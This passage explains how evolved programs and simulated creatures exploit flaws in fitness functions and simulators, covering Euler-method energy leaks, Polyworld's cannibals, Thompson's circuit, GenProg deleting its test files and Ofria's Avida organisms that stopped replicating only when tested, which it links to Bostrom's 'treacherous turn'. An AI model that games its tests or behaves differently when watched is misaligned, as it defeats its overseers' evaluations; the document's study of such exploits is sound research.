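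A sleeping program asks the operating system to suspend it for a time. It uses no processor time while suspended, so it never reaches the limit, whereas a program in an endless loop soon does. The limit worked as written, but the experimenters needed to limit the total time each candidate took, including time spent suspended. Lehman and colleagues class the case as a misspecified fitness function.

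They do not say how the sleeping programs scored on the tests. A program that never wakes up cannot return a correct answer, so its only advantage may have been avoiding the penalty for using too much processor time. They also do not say which repair ended this behaviour, only that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions eventually dealt with such cases. A limit on elapsed time would have caught the sleeping programs, because time spent asleep counts towards it.

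## Errors in simulated physics and energy accounting

Organisms in Tierra and Avida compete for processor time, but a simulated body that has to swim, jump or stay alive needs energy. Unlike a real body, it may be able to create energy by exploiting an arithmetic error, a badly handled collision or a rule that lets it give birth without using energy. Most of the evidence is first-hand anecdote, though several designers also published descriptions of their simulators. A fitness function was operating in every case except Polyworld, which used one only until its population could sustain itself.

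### How Euler's method adds energy

A physics simulator moves its world forward in short time steps. At each step it calculates the forces on every body and uses them to update velocities and positions, which is called numerical integration. Euler's method, the simplest version, treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step. The Monash University course notes *Lectures 7&8* introduce it as "a nasty hack (which just about everyone uses anyway)".

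The trouble shows up even in a weight that swings on a spring without friction. Let $x$ be the weight's distance from the middle and $v$ its velocity. The spring gives it an acceleration of $-\omega^2 x$, where $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per second (a full swing is about 6.28 radians). With a time step of $h$, Euler's method gives

$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x.$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac12(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. When we put in the new values, the terms containing $xv$ cancel, which leaves

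$$E' = \tfrac12\left(v'^2 + \omega^2 x'^2\right) = \left(1 + \omega^2 h^2\right)E.$$

The energy should stay the same, but Euler's method increases it at every step, wherever the weight is in its swing. On a graph of $v$ against $\omega x$, the true motion is a circle. An Euler step follows a tangent to the circle, so it always ends slightly outside, where the energy is higher.

At 10 radians per second and a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 1 per cent per step, or about 2.7-fold in 100 steps. Faster motion is much worse:

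| Radians per second | Swings per second | Energy after 100 steps of 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.01 times the original |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.7 times |
| 20 | 3.2 | 50 times |
| 50 | 8.0 | 4.9 billion times |

According to *Lectures 7&8*, shorter steps slow the build-up of error but never eliminate it. In this example, halving the step to 0.005 seconds reduces the energy growth over one second from 2.7-fold to 1.65-fold. Over a time $T$, the energy grows by a factor of roughly $e^{\omega^2 h T}$, so if the frequency doubles, the step must be a quarter as long to keep the growth about the same.

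A much better method changes only the order of the calculation, updating the velocity first and then using the new velocity to update the position. With this method, the energy in the 10-radian example fluctuates by about 5 per cent either way but does not grow. Mathematicians call methods of this kind symplectic.

### Sims's swimmers and jumpers

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim, using their speed through the water as the fitness function. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator at first used Euler's method, which worked well for typical motion. Errors could accumulate when motion was faster, and some creatures evolved to exploit them by twitching small body parts quickly. This gave them free energy, which let them swim at unrealistic speeds.

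Small parts probably suited this because they are light. A block half as long, wide and thick as another has an eighth of the mass, so the same force accelerates it eight times as much. In Sims's 1994 design, a muscle's maximum strength depended on the maximum cross-section of the two parts it joined. If this meant the cross-section of the larger part, a tiny flap on a big body would have had a very powerful muscle. The joints also had springs that pushed back when a part reached its limit of movement, so a flap rattling against that limit would have behaved much like the weight on a spring.

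With Euler's method, even drag can become a source of energy. Suppose the water slows a part at a rate of $c$ times its velocity. Each step then gives

$$v' = (1 - ch)\,v.$$

If $ch$ is small, the part slows down as it should, but if $ch$ is 2.5, it reverses direction at every step and moves 50 per cent faster each time. Small parts have a larger $c$ because they have more surface for their mass. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether the swimmers gained their energy from drag, the joints or something else.

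Sims's scoring may have contributed too. He gave extra weight to speed in the final phase of the test so that steady swimming would score better than a single push at the start. If he already used this weighting when he was using Euler's method, it would have favoured swimmers whose energy kept growing.

He scored jumpers on the greatest height reached by the lowest part of the body. Some struck the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. In other runs, creatures grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them, because the simulator did not conserve momentum properly. When one part of a real body hits another, the two parts push on each other equally and in opposite directions, so the blow cannot by itself move the whole body.

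The simulator that Sims described in 1994 used a Runge–Kutta method, which calculates the forces at several points within each step and shortens the step when the estimated error is too large. It typically took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second. With the longest of these, Euler's method would multiply the energy of the 10-radian spring by about 24 in one second, whereas the standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method would lose about 0.06 per cent. The simulator also shortened a step if it would make bodies overlap too far. These features were presumably part of the repair.

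After the repairs, the swimmers that evolved paddled, wagged their tails or wound through the water like snakes. Jumpers evolved too, though with less variety. Sims thought that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors. That seems too strong, because selection can only favour a leak if some mutant happens to trigger it and scores better as a result. Sims would also not have noticed leaks that no creature triggered.

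### Soft robots that sank into the ground

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots made of small elastic cells, again with a fitness function that rewarded locomotion. To save computing time, their simulator set each robot's time step separately, using shorter steps for robots with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and longer steps for robots with few.

Lehman and colleagues describe simulated robots that evolved to exploit a flaw in collision detection. The robots' bodies shrank to a few cells, which lengthened the simulator's time step. During a long step, the lowest cells could pass into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed them back up. These pushes added energy that the robots had not produced themselves, making them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

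Real ground begins to resist a falling cell as soon as they touch. In the simulator, the cell kept its full speed until the end of the step, and the ground then pushed back as if the cell had been compressing it all along. If the push is proportional to the depth $d$, as it is for a spring of stiffness $k$, the ground now holds an energy of

$$\tfrac12 k d^2$$

that the cell never gave up. At the same falling speed, a step ten times as long lets the cell sink ten times as deep and can add a hundred times as much energy.

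*Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019) used the soft-body engine Voxelyze, with cells 1 centimetre wide and time steps of 0.000453 seconds. A cell falling at one metre per second would sink at most 0.45 millimetres into the ground before the next collision check, less than a twentieth of its width. With time steps ten times as long, it could sink nearly half its width.

An upward push does not move a robot sideways, so the robots must also have had some asymmetry in their shape or movement that turned the vibration into travel. Selection could gradually improve that asymmetry once the free energy was available.

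Cheney's team linked the time step to a robot's size, which in effect let the robot's genes set it. Tierra had a similar weakness when it based an organism's time slice on the size of its memory block. The organism 72etq doubled its block without having more to copy. In both systems, the designers had a sensible reason for linking the setting to size, but size could also change for other reasons.

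The team made three changes to get more realistic movement. They increased the damping on contact with the ground, which removed some of the energy from each push. They raised the minimum size of a robot, which ruled out the bodies with the longest time steps. They also changed the calculation of the time step so that cells would not sink as far. Only the last change dealt with the cause, but Lehman and colleagues do not say whether it would have been enough by itself, nor do they describe the robots that evolved afterwards.

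In the 2019 experiments, every design ran with the same time step, so a robot could not lengthen it by shrinking. When two surface cells collided, the engine joined them with a temporary damped beam until they separated. *Evolution Gym* (2022) introduced a two-dimensional soft-robot simulator that combines a symplectic integrator with contact forces proportional to the depth of overlap. The kind of push that drove Cheney's robots is therefore still in ordinary use, and other methods are needed to keep it harmless.

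One precaution is to limit how often a robot's controller can change its commands. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024), which used the *Evolution Gym* simulator, allowed changes only at every fifth time step to limit high-frequency motion that might become unstable. The fastest back-and-forth movement that a controller can command then takes ten steps instead of two. The limit would also rule out some fast movements that the simulator could have handled correctly.

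### An aircraft brake with no force

The error in Robert Feldt's aircraft brake simulation was in how the computer stored a number. Lehman and colleagues place the brake on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's own papers say it was installed on a runway. The aircraft hooks on to a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a program sets the brake pressure on the drums every 10 metres.

The program in Feldt's *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999) had to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes within 335 metres, without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable, subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g or exceeding the strength of the aircraft. The fitness function added up penalties for failing these requirements, so a perfect program would score zero. At the highest energy the system had to handle, 88.1 million joules, stopping in 335 metres takes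 an average force of about 263 kilonewtons. This is nearly three quarters of the cable's limit, so the program cannot brake gently at first and still meet both limits.

The first controllers seemed too good, so Feldt looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm. He found none, then checked the simulator, where the enormous forces the controllers created sometimes overflowed to zero.

A whole number stored in 16 bits can go up to 65,535, and adding one more gives zero. Lehman and colleagues call the error a floating-point overflow, but in the usual floating-point format a number that is too large becomes "infinity" instead of returning to zero. The simulator may have converted the force to a whole number at some point, or the description may be slightly imprecise.

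A brake with no force should also have scored badly, since the aircraft would run off the end. Under the rules in Feldt's papers, an overrun brought at least 80 per cent of the maximum penalty for that requirement. The overflow may have affected only the force that the simulator compared with the safety limits, leaving the aircraft to slow down as usual. That would fit the report that these controllers seemed to brake even heavy bombers very efficiently. Or Feldt may have scored overruns more leniently in 1997.

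Neither the anecdote nor the requirements show exactly how he repaired the calculation. The controllers in his 1999 paper, however, had ordinary weaknesses. He evolved 400 of them and tested each on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. They often slightly exceeded the 2.8 g limit with light, fast aircraft, and they put too much force on the hook of heavy, fast ones or failed to stop them in time.

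None of the 400 exceeded the limit for the cable, so Feldt suggested that a weaker and perhaps cheaper cable might do. An overflow in the cable calculation could have produced the same result. But the simulator recorded excessive forces on the hook, so it was no longer recording every large force as zero.

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) originally wanted to evolve many different programs for the same task, so that when one failed, the others would probably still work. An error in the simulator would have been especially damaging because all the programs would have evolved in it and could have acquired the same fault. He warned that the test environment must be free from errors because it is a single point of failure. The overflow also gave him ideas for using evolution to find bugs deliberately, which became early work in search-based software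 engineering.

### Walking up walls

Sims built his creatures for a Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer. Later researchers repeated his work on ordinary PCs, some using ready-made physics engines. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* covers this work, including a new version of Sims's system, and describes deficiencies in such engines. A ready-made engine saves a lot of programming, but the experimenter may know little about how it handles unusual movements.

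The developers of NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives) ran into this problem with Torque, a commercial game engine. In NERO, a player trains a team of simulated robots whose neural networks evolve while the game is running. The player's training goals determine the fitness function. Players can put walls around the robots to teach them to go around obstacles.

During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the Torque engine but do not explain what went wrong. The developers closed the loophole, and the robots then evolved to walk around the walls. The fitness function needed no change, because the robots had been getting past the obstacles as the player wanted, though by a route the game's designers had meant to be impossible.

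Errors in a simulator can also make a task harder. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target when a change to the simulator disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution then took five times as long. The evolved networks turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round a little. They repeated this until the arm reached the target. This gave the arm no free energy, and a real arm with a broken motor might be able to do the same.

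### Free energy at birth in Polyworld

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld is a flat simulated world whose inhabitants have bodies, colour vision and neural networks for brains. They can eat, mate, fight and move, all of which uses energy, and those that run out die. When two of them overlap and both try to mate, the simulator combines their genes to make a child, whereas Tierra's organisms copy themselves.

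Polyworld may start with a temporary fitness function that rewards eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve (Yaeger, *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*). If the population falls below a minimum, the simulator can use the fitness scores to choose parents for new organisms. Once the organisms keep up their numbers by mating, which some populations do from the start, the scores no longer matter.

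In early versions of Polyworld, parents gave none of their energy to their offspring. The simulator gave each newborn a generous supply instead, and dead organisms became food. According to *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger's later commentary on recordings of his runs, organisms stayed where they were born, mated with each other, killed each other and ate the dead. He called them "indolent cannibals" and began to worry because, for a while, he got no other kind of population.

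Suppose a newborn starts with 100 units of energy that its parents didn't supply, and the parents use 30 units to mate, kill it and eat it. They gain 70 units each time, and can repeat this for as long as they live. If they had to supply the 100 units, they would lose 30 each time.

Yaeger fixed the problem by making each parent give its child a fraction of its own remaining energy, with the fraction set by a gene. A newborn therefore contains no more energy than its parents gave up. However, the experimenter could still specify a minimum amount of energy for a dead body, and if that minimum were higher than the parents' contribution, producing and eating a newborn could again yield a net gain of energy. Yaeger also plotted the energy entering and leaving the world's food supply, which should balance in the long run if nothing creates energy.

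The organisms did eat their offspring, but this may not have been the main benefit of their behaviour. When Yaeger stopped dead organisms from turning into food, populations of the same kind still evolved, and he concluded that their main advantage was having mates close by. If he ran this test before the repair, free births may have helped the organisms with or without cannibalism, because a couple could produce one well-supplied child after another without using up their own reserves.

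After the energy budget was added, the behaviour appeared only occasionally, mostly near the corners of the world, where organisms that moved badly tended to collect. In *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger recalls that he still saw clusters and moving swarms, but never saw the static populations again. Later organisms slowed down at food, circled it while eating and followed one another. The repair alone cannot explain these later behaviours, because Yaeger was changing the program almost continuously and never saw the circling and following in organisms with the older type of neural network.

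Another early population, the "edge runners", spent most of their lives running around the edge of the world. According to *Polyworld Movies*, they bred so quickly that they reached the population limit, which prevented organisms with other habits from reproducing. Yaeger had set that limit to keep the computation manageable. Balancing the energy budget would not have removed the advantage of reaching it first.

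## How researchers find and judge an exploit

Larry Yaeger noticed Polyworld's cannibals because he could watch them, but most exploits are harder to spot. A researcher usually starts with a result that looks wrong, then has to find out what produced it, whether it depends on a quirk of the code, and what to do about it. The manuals for Tierra and Avida describe tools for this work in detail, but most accounts of people catching real exploits are first-hand anecdotes. The best-documented case is Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which he analysed in a published paper.

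### Warning signs

The most familiar warning is a score that is too good, or good too early. Robert Feldt's brake controllers were nearly perfect almost from the start, on a problem he had expected to be hard. The way high scores spread can also be suspicious. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which GenProg, a program-repair system, scored candidates by how closely their output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, though they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, which made the test give full marks to that candidate and all its peers. A genuine improvement takes time to spread from parents to offspring, so when many candidates improve at once, something they share has probably changed.

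Researchers can also spot an exploit when a program looks too simple for its task. Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn to tell food from poison. They chose the edible objects at random in each generation, so a network could not inherit the answer and had to learn from reward and punishment during its lifetime. Yet some of the best networks had hardly any connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had presented food and poison alternately, so a network could succeed by eating every second object. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

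A solution that looks too simple is not necessarily an exploit, however. Babak Hodjat's multiplexer solutions seemed to have too few rules, but they gave the right answer for every input. A perfect score can also be legitimate. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense the trail beneath them but not where it ended, and they lost fitness for stepping off it, so the experimenters expected even the best to go one step too far. One organism scored perfectly by counting its steps and stopping at the end.

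Lehman and colleagues treat the step counter as a legitimate solution, although a fixed count works only on a trail of matching length, much as the minimal networks worked only when food and poison alternated. The two cases differ mainly in what the experimenters wanted to know. Grabowski's team wanted organisms that could follow a trail and got them, but Ellefsen's team was studying how networks learn, and its networks had avoided learning.

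An exploit in Avida came to light when reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction noticed two peaks in the data where they would have expected one. The populations differed in genome length. Gains and losses of single instructions would tend to spread lengths around one average, but one group was near 50 instructions and another near twice that. This suggested a sudden jump, which the researchers traced to organisms copying their whole genome twice.

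Sometimes only a specialist can see that a result is wrong. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert saw chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept. Poor results can also reveal a problem. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen noticed that evolution was taking five times as long as before, which led them to discover that a motor in their simulated robot arm was disabled.

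These signs mostly reveal large effects. An exploit that raised a score by 3 per cent would look like ordinary progress, so nobody would have a reason to investigate it.

### Reading the evolved program

The quickest way to check simulated bodies is to watch them. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and at first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some scored well by being towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, and some creatures improved their jumps almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw long poles with heavy heads. They kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air.

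Researchers have to follow a digital organism's code as it runs, because the organism has no body to watch. Tierra's debugger can execute one instruction per second or one per keypress, and it displays the processor's registers. It normally switches to another organism when a time slice ends, but a tracking mode keeps it on the same one.

Researchers can work out what a parasite is doing from a few numbers on a screen. In the sample screen in Ray's manual, a parasite is running code outside its own block. The parasite begins at address 12,595 and its daughter at 30,199. The processor is reading from 12,632 and writing to 30,236, both 37 places along. The parasite has 45 instructions and the counter stands at 7, so it must have copied 38 instructions (numbers 0 to 37) but not yet advanced the two addresses. This is consistent with the processor being at a do-nothing instruction, because the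 ancestor's copy loop has a template at that point. The stack holds the address 12,628, which lies inside the parasite, so the processor will return to the parasite's own code when the host's procedure ends. If the host were a hyper-parasite, the processor would never use that address.

Stepping through code like this is too slow for a whole soup, so Tierra can set flags that record whose code each saved genotype has run, whose instructions it has copied and whose templates it has matched. Researchers can use the flags to choose which organisms to examine, but not to separate hosts from parasites, because a flag shows only that something happened, not how often. One flag marks genotypes that copied their own instructions while running another organism's code, as parasites do. In the manual's sample listing, the only five genotypes with any flags set all have this one, but all five had also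 run their own code, and other organisms had run it too.

Keeping these records slows the simulator considerably but does not affect what happens in a run. A researcher can therefore leave recording off and, if something odd turns up, repeat the run from the same random seed with recording on.

Tierra also saves the code of successful organisms, but it permanently keeps only genotypes that become common enough, such as those that reach 2 per cent of the population. Ray found a self-sufficient organism of 69 instructions that had appeared when the dominant ones had 79. According to its record, its parent had 85, so a single genetic event had removed 16 instructions. He could not check this because Tierra had not kept the parent's code. Repeating the run with a lower threshold might have recovered it.

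Avida can run a genome by itself in a test environment and print every instruction as it executes. To find out which instructions a behaviour needs, the researcher disables one, runs the altered genome, restores the instruction and moves on to the next. Biologists call this a knock-out experiment when they do it with genes. Ofria, Bryson and Wilke report that the hardest of Avida's nine logic operations needs at least 19 instructions, and that organisms that had evolved it needed a median of 28. Lehman and colleagues give a range of 17 to 43, so either some organisms needed fewer than the supposed minimum or the figures come from different ways of counting.

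Researchers who disable instructions one at a time can miss backups. If two instructions can each do the same job, disabling only one has no effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. A genome that has recently doubled could contain many such pairs.

Researchers also learn little from knock-outs about how a behaviour arose. To find out, they can use Avida to reconstruct the line of descent from the ancestor, then undo single mutations along it. In three of the 23 populations that evolved the hardest operation, the mutation just before the one that produced it was harmful, in some cases halving the rate of reproduction. When the researchers reversed these harmful mutations, the organisms could no longer perform the operation.

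The test environment runs one organism at a time, so an organism that depends on a neighbour would look sterile. It does not reproduce resource shortages properly. It also has to stop running a program after a certain time, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever reproduce.

### Changing the machine but not the rules

Reading the code shows how an organism works, but not always whether it relies on a quirk. A more direct test is to change something that should make no difference under the stated rules. If the behaviour changes, it depended on more than those rules. Several of the systems described so far would allow such a test:

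| Change | Stated rule that stays the same | What the change could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Use Avida's random scheduler instead of the exact one | Processor time is proportional to merit | Effects of organisms running in step |
| Shorten a physics simulator's time step | The laws of motion | Free energy from rounding or late collisions |
| Evaluate a solution's rules in another order | The rules themselves, if the specification leaves their order open | Solutions that rely on the order |
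| Move an evolved circuit to another part of a chip | All cells work alike | Reliance on the electrical properties of one area |

One way to run the test is to move an evolved organism to the altered machine. This is quick and shows whether that organism depends on the old machine. Another is to repeat the whole evolutionary run, which shows whether similar organisms would evolve without the quirk. This requires many runs on both machines, because even a harmless change can lead evolution to a different result. Passing either test shows only that an organism does not depend on the feature that changed.

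### Thompson's circuit

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a circuit that he examined in both ways. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can be rewired by loading new settings. The chip had a 64 by 64 grid of cells, and he used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass the result on. The genome was the 1,800 bits that held the settings for these hundred cells.

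The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, ideally by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, and the circuit had to measure periods around a hundred thousand times as long, which many people thought impossible.

Thompson tested each circuit on the real chip with five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. If $i_t$ is the reading for burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of low and high tones, the score was

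$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|.$$

Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, which differ by only 0.7 per cent, so that a circuit that passed its input straight to its output would score zero. When he set them equal, such a circuit got a small score because the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two tones, and evolution got stuck on these useless circuits.

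Adrian Thompson started with 50 random genomes and ran 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

To find out which cells contributed to the output, Thompson first traced every wired path that could lead to it. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a path. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 and measured the score again. If the score was no worse, the program left the cell fixed and tried another. Because the program disabled more and more cells together, it could reveal backups that disabling one cell at a time would miss. For some cells in one corner,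 fixing each cell made too little difference to measure, but fixing them all did visible damage. Thompson tested these by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

Thompson was left with a working circuit of 32 cells. Some had no wired path to the output, but the circuit performed worse when he held them at a constant value. Doing this to most of these cells had small effects, such as stray pulses or a slight delay, but for one cell the effect was severe, even though nothing used that cell's own result. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

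Thompson also changed the temperature. The chip had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly in that range. He heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The hot circuit occasionally dropped to 0 volts during the high tone, and the cold one occasionally jumped to 5 volts during the low tone. The circuit's only measure of time was the speed of its components, which varies with temperature.

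Finally, he loaded the last generation into a different part of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations in the new place, performance was perfect again.

Lehman and colleagues' account is more dramatic than these results. They say the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature, but Thompson measured perfect performance over a range of 10 degrees and small faults just outside it. They also say it exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one particular chip. Thompson raises that possibility but reports no test on a second chip. The 7 per cent loss does show that the best circuit relied on some property of the area where it had evolved.

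Whether Thompson's evolved circuit was an exploit depends on whose rules one applies. The chip's designers meant the cells to behave as logic gates that affect each other only through their wires, and the circuit did not work that way. But Thompson had set out to let evolution use whatever the silicon could physically do. For practical use, he planned to test every circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly during evolution.

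### Ofria's isolated test

Varying the conditions of a test helps less if organisms can benefit from behaving inconsistently. Charles Ofria encountered this problem in Avida while studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. At these rates, slow replicators can displace fast ones if mutations harm the slow ones less, according to Caltech's announcement of related work by its researchers. Organisms in Avida can also gain an advantage by performing logic operations. Ofria wanted to exclude that advantage to study robustness by itself.

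According to Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria had the system pause at every new mutation and run the mutant apart from the population to measure how fast it replicated. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. This should have stopped replication rates from rising, and at first it did, but later they began to climb again.

Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They looked dead in the test but replicated faster than their ancestors in the population, where the inputs varied.

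A simple program can do this. Suppose an organism stops copying whenever $k$ particular bits of its input match their values in the test. It will always stop in the test. In the population, where inputs are random, it will stop with probability $2^{-k}$, which is half the time for one bit and about 3 per cent for five. Even the one-bit version could spread if the hidden improvement more than made up for the lost reproduction, and further mutations could then make the response more specific.

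The deletion rule also had a gap. It removed only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so a mutant that did not replicate at all passed. If the system compared the test results of parent and offspring, the rule would even have preserved the trick. A mutant that lost the response would start replicating in the test and appear faster than its parent, so the system would delete it.

Ofria then drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as the population's. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded operations only some of the time. They could have used the random inputs to do this, for example by performing an operation only when an input was odd.

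A mutant that performs the operation with probability $p$ passes one test with probability $1-p$. The system tests only new mutants, so it does not test exact copies of those that pass. With $p = \tfrac12$, half of such mutants pass, and their descendants then earn the reward about half the time. Testing each mutant $n$ times would reduce its chance of passing to $(1-p)^n$. With ten tests, this chance is less than one in a thousand at $p = \tfrac12$, but 35 per cent at $p = 0.1$. More testing would therefore have favoured organisms that performed the operation rarely.

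Ofria eventually solved the problem by abandoning the separate test and tracking replication rates along each lineage in the population itself. He removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer gain by behaving differently in the test and in the population, because the system now measured the replication that gave them their advantage.

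This is Ofria's own account, and it doesn't include mutation rates, numbers of generations or the code of an organism that stopped. His diagnosis is convincing mainly because changing the inputs changed what evolved.

Muehlhauser (2021) later retold the story in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concern that an AI system might behave well in a controlled environment so that people would release it. The comparison is a useful warning about tests, since any test that removes whatever fails it will favour candidates that behave differently elsewhere. It fits the organisms less well, because Bostrom imagines a system that realises good behaviour will serve its goals, whereas Ofria's organisms had merely inherited programs that stopped when they received certain numbers.

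### Patch it, keep it or throw out the data

Researchers usually patch an exploit once they understand it, as Sims did with his physics and the NERO team did with its climbable walls. A patch can open another loophole. Krcah changed his score to rule out motionless towers, and somersaulting poles evolved instead. Sims had scored his jumpers on the height of the lowest part of the body. If that meant whichever part was lowest at each moment, a creature could not have raised its score by swinging its feet above its head, as Krcah's poles did.

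Researchers can also turn the quirk into a setting, as Ray did with Tierra's limits on births. Avida similarly has an option to reject offspring that would always differ from their parents. This would presumably have stopped the genome doublings, since a parent with that kind of copy loop always produces a longer offspring. A researcher interested in gene duplication would leave the option off. The drawback is that two experiments with the same software may have different rules, so readers need to know which settings each one used.

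When Ray rewrote Tierra's virtual processor in 1991, he made a more unusual decision to keep the old behaviour for historical reasons. One of the four registers had been useless since he dropped the feature it served, and organisms could not take in or send out data. He was replacing all the code anyway, so he could have fixed these flaws with little extra work, but he left them in and remarked that life had proliferated in spite of them.

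The new code made the design much easier to change. The three instruction sets that Ray added in 1992 removed most of the flaws, and from version 4.1 users could define a set in a file that the simulator reads when it starts. He preserved the original set as one of these files, so users could choose whether to include the flaws he had kept on purpose, and organisms that had evolved with them could still run. Keeping the old set also let him compare how evolution proceeded under all four sets.

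Some researchers keep a surprising result and study it. Antoine Frénoy did this with overlapping genes that he had first taken for an artefact of Aevol. Carole Knibbe, one of Aevol's developers, nearly dismissed another result from the system. Her genomes, including their non-coding parts, were smaller when mutation rates were higher, and she thought this trivial. When she mentioned it to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor, he told her that no model had predicted it for the non-coding part. The result led to a general mathematical model of genome size. In both cases, someone who knew more about real genomes had to point out that the result was interesting. Other researchers may well have discarded similar findings because they had no such conversation.

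Discarding affected data can be reasonable if the exploit is unrelated to the research question. Misevic excluded populations whose genomes had doubled. Exclusion alone is risky because the excluded populations may differ from the rest in other ways, and genomes had doubled about four times as often in sexual populations as in asexual ones. He avoided this problem in additional runs that limited changes in genome length. William Punch's physicists went further and ended the collaboration after their second model failed like the first.

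### What the collected anecdotes can show

Much of this evidence comes from one article. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes representing the work of more than 50 researchers. The people who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors. Lehman and colleagues describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection.

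"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" contains first-hand accounts of what went wrong in experiments and how the researchers dealt with it, which journal articles seldom include. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually report only their final, successful experiments, and that many consider surprise too subjective to publish. The accounts cover physics engines, program repair, robots and self-copying programs, so they are good evidence that unintended solutions can arise in very different systems.

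"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution", a collection of 32 anecdotes, cannot show how often exploits arise. People without a surprising story had no reason to reply to the request for anecdotes, and the editors then picked the best of those they received. We don't know how many experiments the contributors ran without incident. Many of the anecdotes are also about legitimate solutions or resemblances to biology rather than exploits. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may be true, and experienced researchers apparently agree, but the editors could have assembled the same collection whether one experiment in three produced a surprise or one in a hundred.

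The details also need checking against the original papers, where these exist. Thompson's circuit was less fragile than the anecdote implies, and Feldt's papers describe an aircraft brake on a runway, not an aircraft carrier. Neither discrepancy affects the main point of the anecdote. But many of the other anecdotes have no detailed published record, and some contributors were recalling work from more than twenty years earlier.

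Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but the answers would still depend on what people remember and choose to report. A better estimate could come from rerunning the evolved organisms from a set of published experiments, chosen before anyone knew of a problem, on altered versions of their virtual machines or simulators. The proportion that failed would at least indicate how often organisms rely on quirks that those alterations could reveal.

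## Reinforcement-learning agents that exploit bugs in games and simulators

Programs that learn by trial and error also exploit flaws in their simulated worlds. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated arena, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, determines which action it takes in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The experimenter defines the reward, so it serves much the same purpose as a fitness function. The main difference is that training usually improves one policy over many attempts, while evolution compares many individuals.

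### Two tricks in Q\*bert

In one well-known case, an evolutionary algorithm found flaws in Q\*bert, a game that researchers mainly use to test reinforcement learning. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, avoiding enemies and changing the colour of each cube by landing on it. When all the cubes have changed, the next level begins.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks with about 1.7 million parameters to play Q\*bert and seven other Atari games. In each round, their algorithm made 798 randomly altered versions of the current network and tested each in one game. It then produced the next network by combining the changes in the 50 best versions, giving more weight to those with higher scores. These networks were not digital organisms, because they did not copy themselves and the algorithm selected them by game score.

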